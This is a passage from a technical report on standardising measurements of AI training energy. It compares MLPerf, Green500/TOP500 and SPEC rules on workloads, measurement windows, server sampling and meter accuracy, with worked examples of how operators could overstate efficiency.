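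The best available protocol for training energy attracted about one submitter per round, and then apparently none. Genkina notes in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that Lenovo's results had nothing to be compared with. In an article on the MLPerf Power paper, MLCommons (2025) says the team's most critical need is more submissions. The technical rules are not the only obstacle, since companies enter the speed tests in record numbers.

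Participants still make claims about energy. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements by participating companies, HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack in the open division. The run first took 475 minutes. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by reducing the number of warm-up steps, the early steps in which training makes cautious adjustments, and then to 50 minutes by also using a smaller batch. HPE states that this "translates to 10X energy savings", but it infers the saving from the time and gives no power measurement.

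Inferring energy use from run time is reasonable on one machine, because power at full load doesn't change much, but it can be badly wrong when comparing different machines. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran the Llama 2 fine-tuning test on two kinds of Nvidia chip, the GH200 and the H200. With the same number of chips, the GH200 took 30 to 35% longer, but KRAI observed it drawing about 510 watts, against 700 for the H200. Multiplying power by time shows that the GH200 used 2 to 5% less energy despite being slower.

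### What a standard training workload must state

HPE's result is also a reason for caution about tuning, because the time changed by a factor of nine and a half with the same hardware and model. Most of that saving would probably disappear in a real pre-training run. MLPerf tests only a small part of training, so warm-up can take up much of the test, but a full run has many thousands of further steps. By SPEC's standard, much of the gain from shorter warm-up looks like an optimisation for the benchmark only.

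The number of accelerators also matters. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 to MLPerf's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Multiplying the GPUs by the time gives 189, 211 and 276 GPU-hours, so the largest cluster used 46% more chip time than the smallest for the same result, although CoreWeave calls the scaling near-linear. If the chips drew similar power in all three runs, the energy rose by about the same percentage.

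A standard workload therefore has to state at least the following:

- model architecture and size: the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters every time, so it needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per token although it is the smaller model.
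- data: the dataset, its order, and the way the software cuts it into tokens. A perplexity target means nothing without these.
- sequence length: how many tokens the model takes into account at once. In standard designs each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so longer sequences need more work per token. When MLPerf replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, it made the sequences four times as long.
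- numerical precision: the number format used for each part of the calculation, and any change during the run. AMD describes a fine-tuning run in version 6.0 that switched from 4-bit to 8-bit arithmetic partway through.
- stopping point: either a quality target or a number of tokens. With a token count there is no luck in when the run ends, but the submitter should then report the quality reached, or a fast and useless run could win.
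- number of accelerators: how many took part, and how many others in the same racks stood idle. Quanta, for example, used 64 of the 72 GPUs in a rack so that its results would be easier to compare with clusters of eight-GPU servers.
- permitted tuning: which settings and which parts of the code a submitter may change. LLNL's *Benchmark Overview*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, offers a possible model. Its suite includes MLPerf's Llama test and has a baseline category, in which submitters may change compiler options but not, as a rule, the code.
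- checkpoints and evaluation: whether the run starts from random numbers or a saved model, how often it saves and tests the model, and whether the energy for this counts.

The last item can change the result. Suppose a model reaches its target at step 1,010. If the software tests it every 100 steps, the run ends at step 1,100, 90 steps or about 9% more than it needed. Testing every 10 steps avoids the extra steps but requires 101 tests instead of 11. A real run also saves checkpoints repeatedly, which a two-minute benchmark doesn't need to do, so a benchmark that omits them will make clusters with slow storage look better than they would in a real run.

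### Three candidate workloads

A protocol could have developers train a small reference model, perform a fixed amount of computation, or measure a declared portion of their own training run.

The reference model is the most familiar choice, and the easiest to compare. MLPerf's GPT-OSS 20B test runs on a single server with eight GPUs, and the cloud company Lambda completed it in 96 minutes. A sceptical rival or a university can repeat a test this small. But it doesn't exercise the network that joins thousands of servers, and CoreWeave's figures suggest that efficiency falls as clusters grow. A small reference model would therefore need to be paired with a large one, run at several agreed cluster sizes.

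Even a large test uses far less energy than a real training run. Sustainable Metal Cloud's GPT-3 test used 468 kilowatt-hours on 512 GPUs, while the Allen Institute for AI's pre-training of Olmo 3 32B used about 3,000 times as much. A test of that size is adequate for an efficiency rating, and a company that trains frontier models can't reasonably cite its cost as a reason not to run it.

Reference models age quickly. By version 5.0, MLCommons had retired ten of the 17 tests it had used in MLPerf Training, and version 5.1 replaced two more. GPT-3, a 2020 model, was still the largest pre-training test in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3, which activates only some of its parameters at a time, joined the suite about a year and a half after its release, when this design was already the norm among major new models.

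Replacing tests as they age makes it hard to follow efficiency over many years, but it matters much less when comparing machines tested in the same round. MLCommons could reduce the problem by running the old and new tests on the same machines before each replacement. If ten clusters used about three times as much energy on the new test as on the old, readers could use that ratio to convert roughly between them, though it would vary from one machine to another. Linpack has avoided such breaks since 1993, but as a result it resembles fewer and fewer of the programs that people run.

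A workload defined as a fixed amount of computation would go out of date more slowly. The protocol might require 10²² training operations on any model and report the energy used, which is close to what the Green500 does. But the rules would have to define an operation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can add up to a third to the arithmetic. Counting every operation performed would reward this repetition.

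Low-precision arithmetic makes operation counts an even less reliable measure of training work. Suppose training a model in 16-bit arithmetic takes 10²² operations and 10 megawatt-hours. In 4-bit arithmetic, the same number of operations takes only 4 megawatt-hours, but the model needs 20% more operations to reach the same quality. Energy per operation falls by a factor of 2.5, while the energy to train the model falls by a factor of 2.1, to 4.8 megawatt-hours. With a worse 4-bit method, the model might never reach the same quality, and the rating per operation would be just as good.

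Banning low precision would be a mistake, because its use is not limited to benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the company used a 4-bit format to pre-train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. Supercomputing offers a precedent in HPL-MxP, a companion to Linpack that lets a machine do most of the work in low precision, provided it then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. MLPerf's quality target serves the same purpose for training. In version 6.0, submitters used several different 4-bit methods, and all of them had to reach the required accuracy. The objection therefore rules out a rating per operation but only slightly weakens a measurement of the energy needed to reach a fixed quality.

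A declared slice is the most realistic of the three. The developer would meter, say, a few thousand consecutive steps of a real run and state every item on the list above. This would need almost no extra electricity, since the run is happening anyway, and it would test the current model at its true scale. Outsiders could also check an energy account by multiplying the slice's energy per token by the number of tokens in that stage of training and comparing the result with the reported total. Two developers' slices would not be comparable as ratings, though, because each would cover different work. One slice also could not represent a whole project, since Olmo 3's GPUs behaved so differently in pre-training and in reinforcement learning.

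Developers will reasonably object that a slice reveals trade secrets. Energy per token alone can reveal a model's size. If a competitor knows that a cluster performs about 0.5 trillion training operations per joule, and the developer reports 0.6 joules per token, then each token took 300 billion operations. Training needs roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the model has about 50 billion active parameters. Many companies keep that number confidential, along with their data and precision methods.

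MLPerf's treatment of network layouts suggests a compromise in which the developer keeps sensitive details private but documents how it arrived at the figure. An independent reviewer could see the full description of a slice and its logs, while the public would see only the energy, the type of hardware and a broad range for the model's size. This would protect most of the developer's secrets, but readers would have to trust the reviewer.

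The reference model avoids this problem. It is the best basis for comparing developers' machines, provided they run it at several cluster sizes and with restricted tuning. A slice of the real run would then show how closely the benchmark resembles the cluster's usual work. For instance, a developer whose servers average 9 kilowatts on the reference model but 6 in its own pre-training would need to explain the difference. A fixed amount of computation adds little to these two tests and is the easiest of the three to game.

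## The averaging window

Fixing the workload still leaves open when to measure power. Until 2015, the Green500's rules let operators measure during only part of a run, and several near the top of the list took advantage of this by choosing a period when power was low.

### Why Linpack's power falls

HPL solves its equations by elimination, using some of them to remove unknowns from the rest and then repeating this on the smaller system left over. The remaining work is proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns left, so the machine has done seven-eighths of the work by the time half of them are gone. At a steady speed, it starts the last fifth of the run with about 58% of the unknowns left. By then the matrix, the square table of numbers that holds the equations, has shrunk to about a third of its original size.

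As the matrix shrinks, the chips draw less power because they spend more time waiting for data and for one another. The drop is modest on machines built from ordinary processors. TOP500 gives the example of Muir, a Lawrence Livermore cluster whose power fell by about 8% during a run in 2011.

*Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) compared four machines over the core phase, the part of a run that the benchmark times to calculate performance. Colosse and Sequoia used ordinary processors, while Piz Daint and L-CSC used GPUs.

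| System | Length of core phase | Average power, whole core phase (kW) | First fifth (kW) | Last fifth (kW) | Last fifth compared with the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse, Canada | 7 hours | 398.7 | 398.1 | 398.2 | −0.1% |
| Sequoia, United States | 28 hours | 11,503.3 | 11,628.7 | 11,244.2 | −2.3% |
| Piz Daint, Switzerland | 1.5 hours | 833.4 | 873.8 | 698.4 | −16.2% |
| L-CSC, Germany | 1.5 hours | 59.1 | 63.9 | 46.8 | −20.8% |

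The choice of which part of the run to measure makes no difference on Colosse, but on L-CSC average power is 27% lower in the last fifth of the run than in the first. Linpack versions for Nvidia GPUs often keep the whole matrix in the GPUs' own memory, which is smaller than the servers' main memory. Fast chips finish a matrix of that size quickly, so they spend more of the run with the remaining part of the matrix too small to keep them busy. Some machines on the TOP500 finished the run in as little as five minutes.

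Rohr and colleagues, who ran L-CSC, give its average as 57.2 kilowatts, 3% below the figure in the table. Neither paper explains the difference, but it is far too small to account for the fall.

### The 20% rule

Before the change, a Level 1 measurement had to cover only a fifth of the core phase, or one minute if that was longer. The operator could choose which fifth, provided it lay within the middle 80% of the phase. This seemed safe when most machines behaved like Colosse, because any fifth would give nearly the same result. Leaving out the first and last tenths avoided the warm-up and the final drop. The short window also helped sites with little equipment or very long runs, at a time when the Green500 badly needed more measurements. Of the 267 power figures that Scogland and colleagues counted for the November 2014 list, 233 were estimates and only 34 were measurements, 28 of them at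 Level 1.

The Green500 score divided the speed over the whole run by the power over a chosen fifth of the core phase. On a GPU machine, the highest score came from measuring between 70% and 90% of the core phase, as close to the end as the rule permitted. In November 2013, the TSUBAME-KFC cluster in Japan cut its reported power by 10.9% through its choice of interval, which raised its efficiency score by about 12%. A year later, L-CSC could have raised its score by 23.9%, equivalent to cutting its reported power by about 19%. Its operators measured the whole run instead, and L-CSC still ranked first.

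L-CSC was fourth the following June. According to Rohr and colleagues, the measurements for the machines in first, second, third and fifth place all covered only a period of low power. They estimated that measuring this way could overstate L-CSC's efficiency by up to 30%, about the same as the gap between first place and fourth. All of the measurements were within the rules, but nobody could tell from the list how much of that gap came from better hardware.

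Operators could also exploit the window by changing the clock speed. Suppose a machine draws 100 kilowatts at its normal clock speed, and 70 at a lower one that makes it 15% slower. If the operator lowers the clock only for the measured fifth of the run, the average speed over the whole run falls by 3%. The true average power is 94 kilowatts, but the operator reports 70, which overstates the efficiency by 34%. This works even on a machine that draws constant power at a fixed clock speed, so a better choice of which fifth to measure would not have fixed the rule.

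In November 2014, Scogland proposed in *Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* that the share of the core phase that must be measured rise from 20% to 100%. Scogland, Azose and others later made the same recommendation. They acknowledged that some sites' equipment couldn't cover a whole run and that very long runs would be a problem, but argued that results from a shorter window were unreliable. The choice of window had once changed the result by up to 3%, but could now change it by more than 20%. The working group behind the methodology adopted the recommendation, and the two lists planned to apply it from late 2015.

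The concession about long runs is the part that matters for AI, because a large training run lasts about fifty times as long as Sequoia's 28-hour run, which already counted as long for Linpack.

### The present timing rules

Every measurement level now covers the whole core phase, which must last at least one minute. TOP500 bases the core phase on the performance calculation so that speed and power are measured over the same period. HPL prints the start and end times of this phase, so the operator can match them to the meter's record.

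| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core phase | average power | average power | total energy, with at most 10 seconds unmetered |
| Full run, from launch to finish | not required | average power | total energy |
| Readings to submit | the core-phase average and the data behind it | a series covering the full run, at least 10 in the core phase | at least 10 energy readings in the core phase |
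| Meter | at least one sample per second | at least one sample per second | continuously adds up energy |
| Active idle | optional | at least one measurement | at least one measurement |

At Levels 1 and 2, a meter can combine many samples into one reading, as long as no reading covers more than 10% of the core phase. The operator averages the readings that fall entirely within the phase and discards any that straddle its start or end. In the methodology's example, a ten-minute phase with a reading every five seconds contains 120 intervals. The meter's clock and the benchmark rarely line up, so the operator usually averages 119 readings and loses five seconds of data.

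The 10% allowance is generous because TOP500 wanted to accept the meters many data centres already have, which might record one average every five minutes. Level 3 instead sets a limit in seconds, but this requires a meter that keeps a running total.

### SPEC's sequence

SPEC approaches timing through the order of events. It has one procedure for benchmarks that can run at several loads, and another for those that can run only at full load, usually because they time a fixed job from start to finish. Training to a quality target is a job of this second kind. The control software goes through these steps:

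1. Check that the system is ready, for instance by running a small part of the benchmark, and then warm it up if the benchmark requires this.
2. Start the power readings, then the benchmark.
3. When the benchmark finishes, stop collecting performance data and then power data.
4. Wait for a set time, long enough for the machine to settle.
5. Measure active idle. SPECpower_ssj2008 does this for 240 seconds.

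The tester must report the average power of each segment separately. In SPEC's sample result, a small server draws 119 watts at full load and 56.7 watts, almost half as much, in active idle. A single average over both segments would depend mostly on how long the tester left the server idle.

SPEC also distinguishes degrees of idleness. It asks benchmark designers to decide how quickly an idle machine must answer its first request and how quickly it must return to full performance. If it must do both immediately, they might measure idle power a minute or two after the run. If the machine would sit idle all night in real use, they might wait 30 or 60 minutes. Either choice is acceptable, provided every tester waits the same amount of time.

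### Applying the rules to a 60-day run

The invented run of 16,000 accelerators for 60 days drew an average of 18.5 megawatts, including the network and storage. If its developer followed Level 1 to the letter, the meter could produce one reading every six days. Unless the first reading began exactly when training did, only nine complete readings would fit inside the run, leaving a total of six days unmetered at the start and end. With a reading every five and a half days, the timing of the first reading, whether accidental or deliberate, could still leave only nine complete readings and ten and a half days unmetered.

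How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the readings. Adding up only the metered energy would leave out six days at 18.5 megawatts, or 2,664 megawatt-hours, nearly twice what the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) used to pre-train Olmo 3 32B. Multiplying the average power by the full 60 days, as Level 1 implies, avoids that error but assumes that the missing days resemble the others. They might not, because engineers are most likely to stop a run to fix faults in its first days. If the cluster averaged only 12 megawatts over the missing days, the calculation would overstate the run's energy by about 950 megawatt-hours, or 3.6%.

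Nobody would use a meter that slow. With five-minute readings, the same rule would lose less than ten minutes of a 60-day run. The example shows only that a limit set as a share of the run becomes very loose for a long run, though it is harmless for a ten-minute benchmark. The requirement of ten readings has the same weakness, since a reading every few days can't show a restart or a checkpoint.

Long runs are much easier to measure at Level 3, because a site only has to read an energy counter at the start and end of the run instead of storing and averaging power samples. If the logging software crashes in the third week, the total is still correct as long as the meter keeps counting.

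The meaning of "run" is a more awkward problem. Levels 2 and 3 cover a job from launch to completion, and HPL is a single job. A training run is a long series of jobs, because the software launches again after every failure. If each accelerator fails once in five years on average, 16,000 of them will have about 525 failures in 60 days. A developer could treat each launch as a separate run, meter it perfectly at Level 3, and leave out the time between launches. At ten minutes per restart, that would omit almost 90 hours, or 6% of the calendar time, when the servers are still drawing power.

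SPEC's sequence fits a training benchmark well but a real run less well. It excludes the warm-up, which is right for a rating because the machines being compared should start from the same state. An energy account, however, should include the days of network tests and false starts before a run, which also use electricity. SPEC also measures idle power after the work has finished, while most of the idle time in training occurs mid-run, when thousands of machines wait for one repair. Those machines meet SPEC's definition of active idle because their software is loaded and ready to resume. The developer could measure their idle power once, as SPEC recommends, and use it to check the readings from each stoppage.

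### What traces of training jobs show

Linpack's power declines slowly over the run. In pre-training, the power swings up and down with every step.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes a power trace from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. Each GPU's power falls from near its rated level almost to idle whenever the chips exchange results or save a checkpoint. Most of the variation has a frequency of 0.2 to 3 hertz, so a cycle takes between a third of a second and five seconds. On the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

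*EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a power supply that smooths these swings, describes an H100's power falling by 80% almost instantly. The swings are large enough to show up in grid measurements. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of measurements by Dominion, an American utility, contained a regular 0.40-hertz cycle from AI training, which was at first mistaken for a fault in the grid's stability. A utility's records might therefore give outsiders some independent evidence of when a large run started and stopped.

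Swings this fast cause little metering error over a long training run. Take a GPU that draws 600 watts for two seconds and 100 watts for the next half-second, a cycle of 0.40 hertz with an average of 500 watts. A meter that took an instantaneous reading exactly every five seconds would hit the same point in the cycle each time, and would always show 600 watts or always show 100. But real training steps vary slightly in length, so the readings drift through the cycle, and 60 days of them would average very close to 500. The risk of error is greater in a test that lasts only a few minutes. A meter that keeps a running total of energy avoids the problem in both cases.

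Meta's equipment is a realistic example of what developers have. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. A chip in each rack's power supply reports a measurement every tenth of a second, a processor averages these over one second, and the logging system stores one average every few seconds. The log therefore omits most of the seconds in the run, but it still collects more than a million values per rack in 60 days. The power supplies also read too high, and averaging over time does not remove that error.

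Slower events affect the average more, because a short window can miss them completely. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a power trace of AI2's OLMo 2 7B, an earlier and smaller model than Olmo 3. The GPUs averaged more than 600 watts while training and just over 100 while saving checkpoints. If a cluster like this spent one minute in every thirty on checkpoints, its true average would be about 583 watts, and a window that fell between two checkpoints would overstate it by about 3%. AI2 has since made its checkpoints faster, so 3% is probably too high for its newer models.

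Saving more checkpoints made no measurable difference to energy use in one experiment. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports training a small model for ten passes through its data, once with a single checkpoint and once with ten. A wattmeter recorded 206 watt-hours both times. Each pass also used the same amount of energy, so a few passes would have been enough to predict the total. But a small model takes almost no time to save, and the runs lasted only about 14 minutes, which is rarely long enough for hardware to fail. The result therefore supports extrapolating from part of a run only while the machine repeats the same work. Large-scale pre-training does this between interruptions, so a short window is likely to misrepresent the interruptions.

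Energy use per GPU-hour can also change between training stages, as it did for the Instruct version of Olmo 3. For the 32B Think version, which reasons at length before answering, Morrison and colleagues' figures work out to 1.02 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour in post-training, against 1.35 for the base model. Applying the base model's rate to all of the Think model's GPU-hours would overstate its total energy by only 2%, because post-training took 8% of the hours. If post-training took half of the hours, as it might for a developer that relies more on reinforcement learning, the overstatement would be 14%.

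Some developers now flatten the swings in power to protect the grid and their own equipment. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues run a program on each GPU that performs meaningless arithmetic whenever the real work pauses. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. It removed the pulses from the site's power curve. Nvidia's GB200 can do something similar in hardware, by keeping its power from dropping below a set floor. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this on their H100 trace with a floor of 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. They prefer to combine it with batteries in the racks, which charge during the pauses and waste much less energy.

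Smoothing the power draw makes a short measurement window more reliable, but it also raises the total energy used. Two developers could train the same model on the same hardware and report totals that differ by a tenth because only one had a utility that strictly limited power swings. The total should include this extra electricity, since the run used it, but readers need to know it is included.

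### What a training window must specify

For a rating on a benchmark, MLPerf's start and stop marks and SPEC's sequence already settle most of this. An energy account for a real run needs more, and the traces suggest the following items:

- start event: the moment the machines become reserved for the run. The first training step would be easier to find in a log, but it would leave out the tests and failed launches just before it.
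- end event: the moment the final checkpoint is safely stored, or the machines pass to other work if that is later. Pre-training and post-training may take place months apart on different clusters, so each stage needs its own start and end.
- restarts: the window stays open from the first launch to the last, including repairs and repeated steps. Whether a run that the developer gives up altogether also counts is a question about which computation belongs to the model.
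- checkpoints and evaluation pauses: both stay inside the window. Developers often stop training briefly to test the model, and the idle machines draw power during the test.
- idle reserved machines: spare servers, and servers waiting for repair, count for as long as nobody else can use them.
- smoothing: the developer states whether the machines did artificial work to steady their power, and how much energy it took if known.
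- maximum gap between readings: a fixed time, not a share of the run. Five minutes would suit the meters that many sites already have, and would give 17,280 readings in 60 days.
- missing readings: the developer reports every gap and fills it with an upper limit. TOP500 already treats unmetered network equipment this way, by assuming the maximum power its manufacturer specifies.
- clocks: the meters and the training logs take their time from the same source, or nobody can match a drop in power to the event that caused it.
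- period of the overhead figure: if the developer multiplies by a PUE, it comes from the same weeks as the run. At Meta's site, cooling takes more power in summer. The PUE of the cluster that trained most of the OLMo 2 models varied between 1.1 and 1.2 with how busy it was, a difference of 9% in the final total.

The rule on idle machines could change published figures noticeably. IBM's GPU-hours for Granite 3.0 8B account for all but about 75 days of the run. If its 768 chips stood idle for those days and drew 100 watts each, roughly what AI2's drew while saving checkpoints, they would have used about 138 megawatt-hours, adding 18% to IBM's reported total.

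An energy account should include the electricity a cluster uses while standing idle, even if the developer isn't at fault, as when a supplier is slow to deliver a part. That electricity served no other job, and the purpose of the account is to record energy use, not to assign blame. A developer could reasonably object to counting it in an efficiency rating.

### Metering the whole run or a random part of it

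The remaining choice is whether to meter all of this time or only some of it. When operators measure only part of a supercomputer, TOP500 requires them to choose the part at random and forbids them to look for components that draw less power. A protocol could apply the same principle to time by dividing the 60 days into 1,440 hours, metering a random sample of them, and extrapolating from that sample.

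Suppose the cluster draws 18.5 megawatts while training and 10 while stopped, and that it is stopped for 8% of the hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that it never stops for only part of an hour. The average is then 17.82 megawatts and the total 25,661 megawatt-hours. The standard deviation of the hourly figures, a measure of how much they vary, is 2.31 megawatts. For *n* hours drawn at random from *N*, the estimate of the average should fall within this margin of the true value 95% of the time:

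margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation ÷ √*n*) × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

| Hours metered | Share of the run | Margin (%) | Margin on the total (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.7% | ±5.1 | ±1,320 |
| 144 | 10% | ±2.0 | ±515 |
| 288 | 20% | ±1.3 | ±343 |
| 445 | 31% | ±1.0 | ±257 |
| 1,440 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

These margins cover only sampling error, and the meters add further error. Even so, measuring a random tenth of the run's hours gives the total to within 2%, far closer than most of the figures developers have published. The hours do have to be scattered, though. A single block of 144 hours with no stoppages would put the average at 18.5 megawatts, almost 4% too high, and a developer who could choose the block might find one with so many stoppages that the result was too low. Drawing hours separately for pre-training and each stage of post-training would ensure that every stage is sampled.

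The hours that count have to be drawn after they have passed. A developer that knows them in advance can lower the clock speeds for those hours, just as a Green500 operator could under the 20% rule. But drawing the hours afterward requires the meters to have been running the whole time, and in that case the developer might as well add up all the readings.

Metering the whole run is the better rule in nearly every case because it has no sampling error, requires no choice of window, and seems to be within reach of large developers. Meta's control software, for example, already records the power of each distribution device every second to prevent overloads. Sampling makes sense mainly when the measurement needs something a site can't keep in place for two months, such as borrowed laboratory instruments. An inspector could then choose the hours without telling the developer and check the job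 logs afterwards for any change in clock speed.

Random sampling is more useful for checking an energy total than for producing one. An inspector can't read 60 days of logs for 2,000 servers, but after the run could pick some hours at random and compare the power readings with the training logs and the utility's meter. If the readings were wrong in 5% of the hours, a check of 60 random hours would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same reason, if a developer meters a declared slice of its real run, the slice should begin at a randomly chosen step.

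## Measuring part of a machine, and how accurate the meters are

A developer may measure power for every hour of a training run without having a calibrated meter on every server. Supercomputer operators have the same problem, so the Green500 rules let them meter part of a machine and extrapolate. If a quarter of the servers draw 2 megawatts, the operator reports 8 megawatts for the whole machine. The error in that figure depends on how much the servers' power draw varies, how many servers the operator measures and how it picks them. The meters also add errors, some of which don't shrink as the operator measures more servers.

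### How many servers to measure

Two servers of the same model doing the same work rarely draw the same power. Small manufacturing flaws make some chips leak more current than others, and fans spin faster in warmer spots. Scogland and colleagues (2015) compared the power draw of individual, equally loaded servers or GPUs in six systems. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the power readings divided by their average.

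| System | Unit measured | Workload | Average power (W) | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU Dresden, Germany | server | stress test | 387 | 1.5% |
| Titan, United States | GPU only | fluid dynamics | 91 | 2.0% |
| Calcul Québec, Canada | pair of servers | Linpack | 582 | 2.0% |
| CEA "fat" servers, France | server | Linpack | 972 | 2.0% |
| SuperMUC, Germany | server | prime-number search | 210 | 2.5% |
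| CEA "thin" servers, France | server | Linpack | 367 | 2.8% |

All six fall between about 1.5% and 3%. Scogland and colleagues use this ratio to calculate how many servers, chosen at random, an operator has to measure:

n₀ = (z/λ × σ/μ)²

- *n₀* is the number of servers to measure in a very large machine;
- *σ* is the standard deviation of power across the servers and *μ* is their average power, so σ/μ is the variation in the table;
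- *λ* is the largest error the operator will accept, as a fraction of the average;
- *z* depends on how confident the operator wants to be, and is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

In a machine with only *N* servers, the sample covers a noticeable share of the whole, so slightly fewer are enough:

n = n₀*N* ÷ (n₀ + *N* − 1)

The invented training run used 2,000 servers. If their power varies by 3% and the developer wants to be within 1%, n₀ is (1.96 ÷ 0.01 × 0.03)², or 34.6. The correction lowers this to just over 34, so the developer has to measure 35 servers. A 1% error in the servers' energy use of 24,480 megawatt-hours would be about 245 megawatt-hours.

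The size of the machine hardly affects how many servers must be measured. A cluster of 20,000 servers would also need 35, but halving the permitted error to 0.5% would raise the number for 2,000 servers to 130. The Green500's old Level 1 rule nevertheless required measuring 1/64 of the machine, whatever its size. Scogland and colleagues calculated that, with 2% variation between servers, the error under this rule could be up to 3.2% for a machine with 210 servers, where only four had to be measured, and 0.2% for one with 18,688. They recommended measuring 16 servers or a tenth of the machine, whichever was larger.

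### The present rules and the 40-kilowatt option

TOP500 has since adopted something close to that recommendation. The table gives its requirements for the measured fraction, along with those for the meters.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers to meter | all; or at least 40 kW; or the largest of a tenth of them, 2 kW and 15 servers | all; or the largest of an eighth of them, 10 kW and 15 servers | all |
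| Meter accuracy | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Correction if the meter sits after the power supply | manufacturer's data | test of one power supply | loss measured during the run |

The 40-kilowatt option at Level 1 causes little sampling error for the machines in the 2015 study. CEA's thin servers drew 367 watts each, so an operator would need to measure about 110 of them to reach 40 kilowatts, and the sampling error would be about 0.5%. But five AI servers at 8.5 kilowatts each draw 42.5 kilowatts, enough to meet the threshold. TOP500 also mentions a minimum of 15 servers in a passage about shared enclosures, but its summary table lists 40 kilowatts as sufficient by itself.

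Five servers are too few to estimate the variation reliably, so the calculation has to replace 1.96 with 2.776, a value from the t distribution that allows for small samples. The error is then 2.776 × 3% ÷ √5, or 3.7%, which is about 910 megawatt-hours over the invented run. Measuring 200 servers, a tenth of the total, would reduce the error to 0.4%. A protocol for AI should therefore set the minimum in servers and drop the kilowatt option.

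Even a minimum number of servers has to be set carefully, because TOP500 requires operators to measure a whole enclosure when its servers share power supplies. In some AI systems that enclosure is a rack. In a rack of 72 accelerators at 700 watts each, the accelerators alone draw 50 kilowatts, so measuring a single rack would satisfy Level 1 but wouldn't show how much racks differ.

TOP500 requires a random sample and forbids operators to screen for low-power parts or swap them into the sample. Screening would be easy because, as Scogland and colleagues point out, software can read the voltage setting that the manufacturer programs into each chip, and chips with low settings tend to draw less power. If the power of the 2,000 servers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%, the five lowest would average about 9% below the true mean. The lowest 200 would still average about 5%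 below it, so a large sample doesn't protect against a biased choice.

Fans can bias a sample too. On L-CSC, fan power varied by more than 100 watts per server with temperature and load, much more than the difference between its GPUs. Scogland and colleagues suggest fixing all fans at one speed for a benchmark. A developer can't sensibly do that for a two-month run, so the sample should include servers from the warm and cool parts of the hall.

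TOP500 also forbids operators from estimating and subtracting the power of equipment the meter covers, such as GPUs that the benchmark leaves idle or a storage unit in the same rack. They can exclude equipment only by placing the meter where it doesn't cover that equipment. This can make an honest site's reported power too high. At Calcul Québec, the only meter that met Level 3 also covered transformers, pumps, fans and lights, which drew 30 to 35 kilowatts while the site averaged 397. But an outsider can't check a deduction, and operators would have an incentive to make it too large.

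SPEC is more sceptical about extrapolation and calls its accuracy "questionable". It suggests that benchmark owners add a contingency factor so that the calculated power is never below the real power. A developer who metered five servers would add 3.7% to the result, and one who metered 35 would add 1%. For AI, adding such a factor seems better than a fixed minimum alone, because it gives developers a reason to measure more servers than the rules require.

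### Uneven work in AI training

The range of 1.5% to 3% comes from machines where every server had the same amount of work. Scogland and colleagues assume that power across the servers roughly follows a bell curve with few outliers, and they warn that this would probably not hold if the work were uneven.

In the simplest form of pre-training, every accelerator holds the same model and processes an equal share of the data, so the load is about as balanced as in Linpack. But large models don't fit on one chip, so developers often put successive layers on different groups of chips. Each group passes its output to the next, and some groups sit idle while this pipeline fills and empties. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, list these bubbles among the effects on power that their single-GPU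 tests could not capture. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, some chips may also receive more tokens than others.

Power draw is much less even across servers in reinforcement learning because GPUs that update the model can draw far less power than those that generate answers, as in the Olmo 3 project. Suppose half of the 2,000 servers generate answers at 8.5 kilowatts each and the other half update the model at 4.5. The average is 6.5 kilowatts, with a variation of about 31% instead of 3%. Reaching a 1% error would require measuring about 1,300 servers. In a random sample of five, there is a 6% chance that all five do the same job, which would make the estimate wrong by about 31%.

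Random sampling still works even when servers fall into two distinct groups, because the average of a few dozen randomly chosen servers clusters around the true average. But the assumption of 3% variation no longer holds, and neither does the sample size of 35 that was based on it.

Sampling each group separately solves most of the problem. If servers doing the same job vary by 3%, measuring 20 from each group brings the error back to just under 1%. For machines with several types of server, TOP500 already requires the operator to meter at least a tenth of each type at Level 1 and an eighth at Level 2. A protocol for AI would have to group servers by job as well as by hardware, and the developer would need a log of which server did which job.

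### How accurate the meters are

Level 1 permits a meter error of 5%, which is larger than KAIROS's 3% lead over the second-placed machine on the Green500. If both sites had used meters with errors that large, nobody could be sure which machine was more efficient. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a 5% meter error and the 3.7% sampling error from five servers give a total error of about 6.2%.

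TOP500 lets manufacturers define a meter's accuracy in different ways, including as a hard limit on its error or as one standard deviation. A meter rated at 1% is never wrong by more than 1% if the rating is a hard limit, but if the rating is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, it is wrong by more than 1% about a third of the time.

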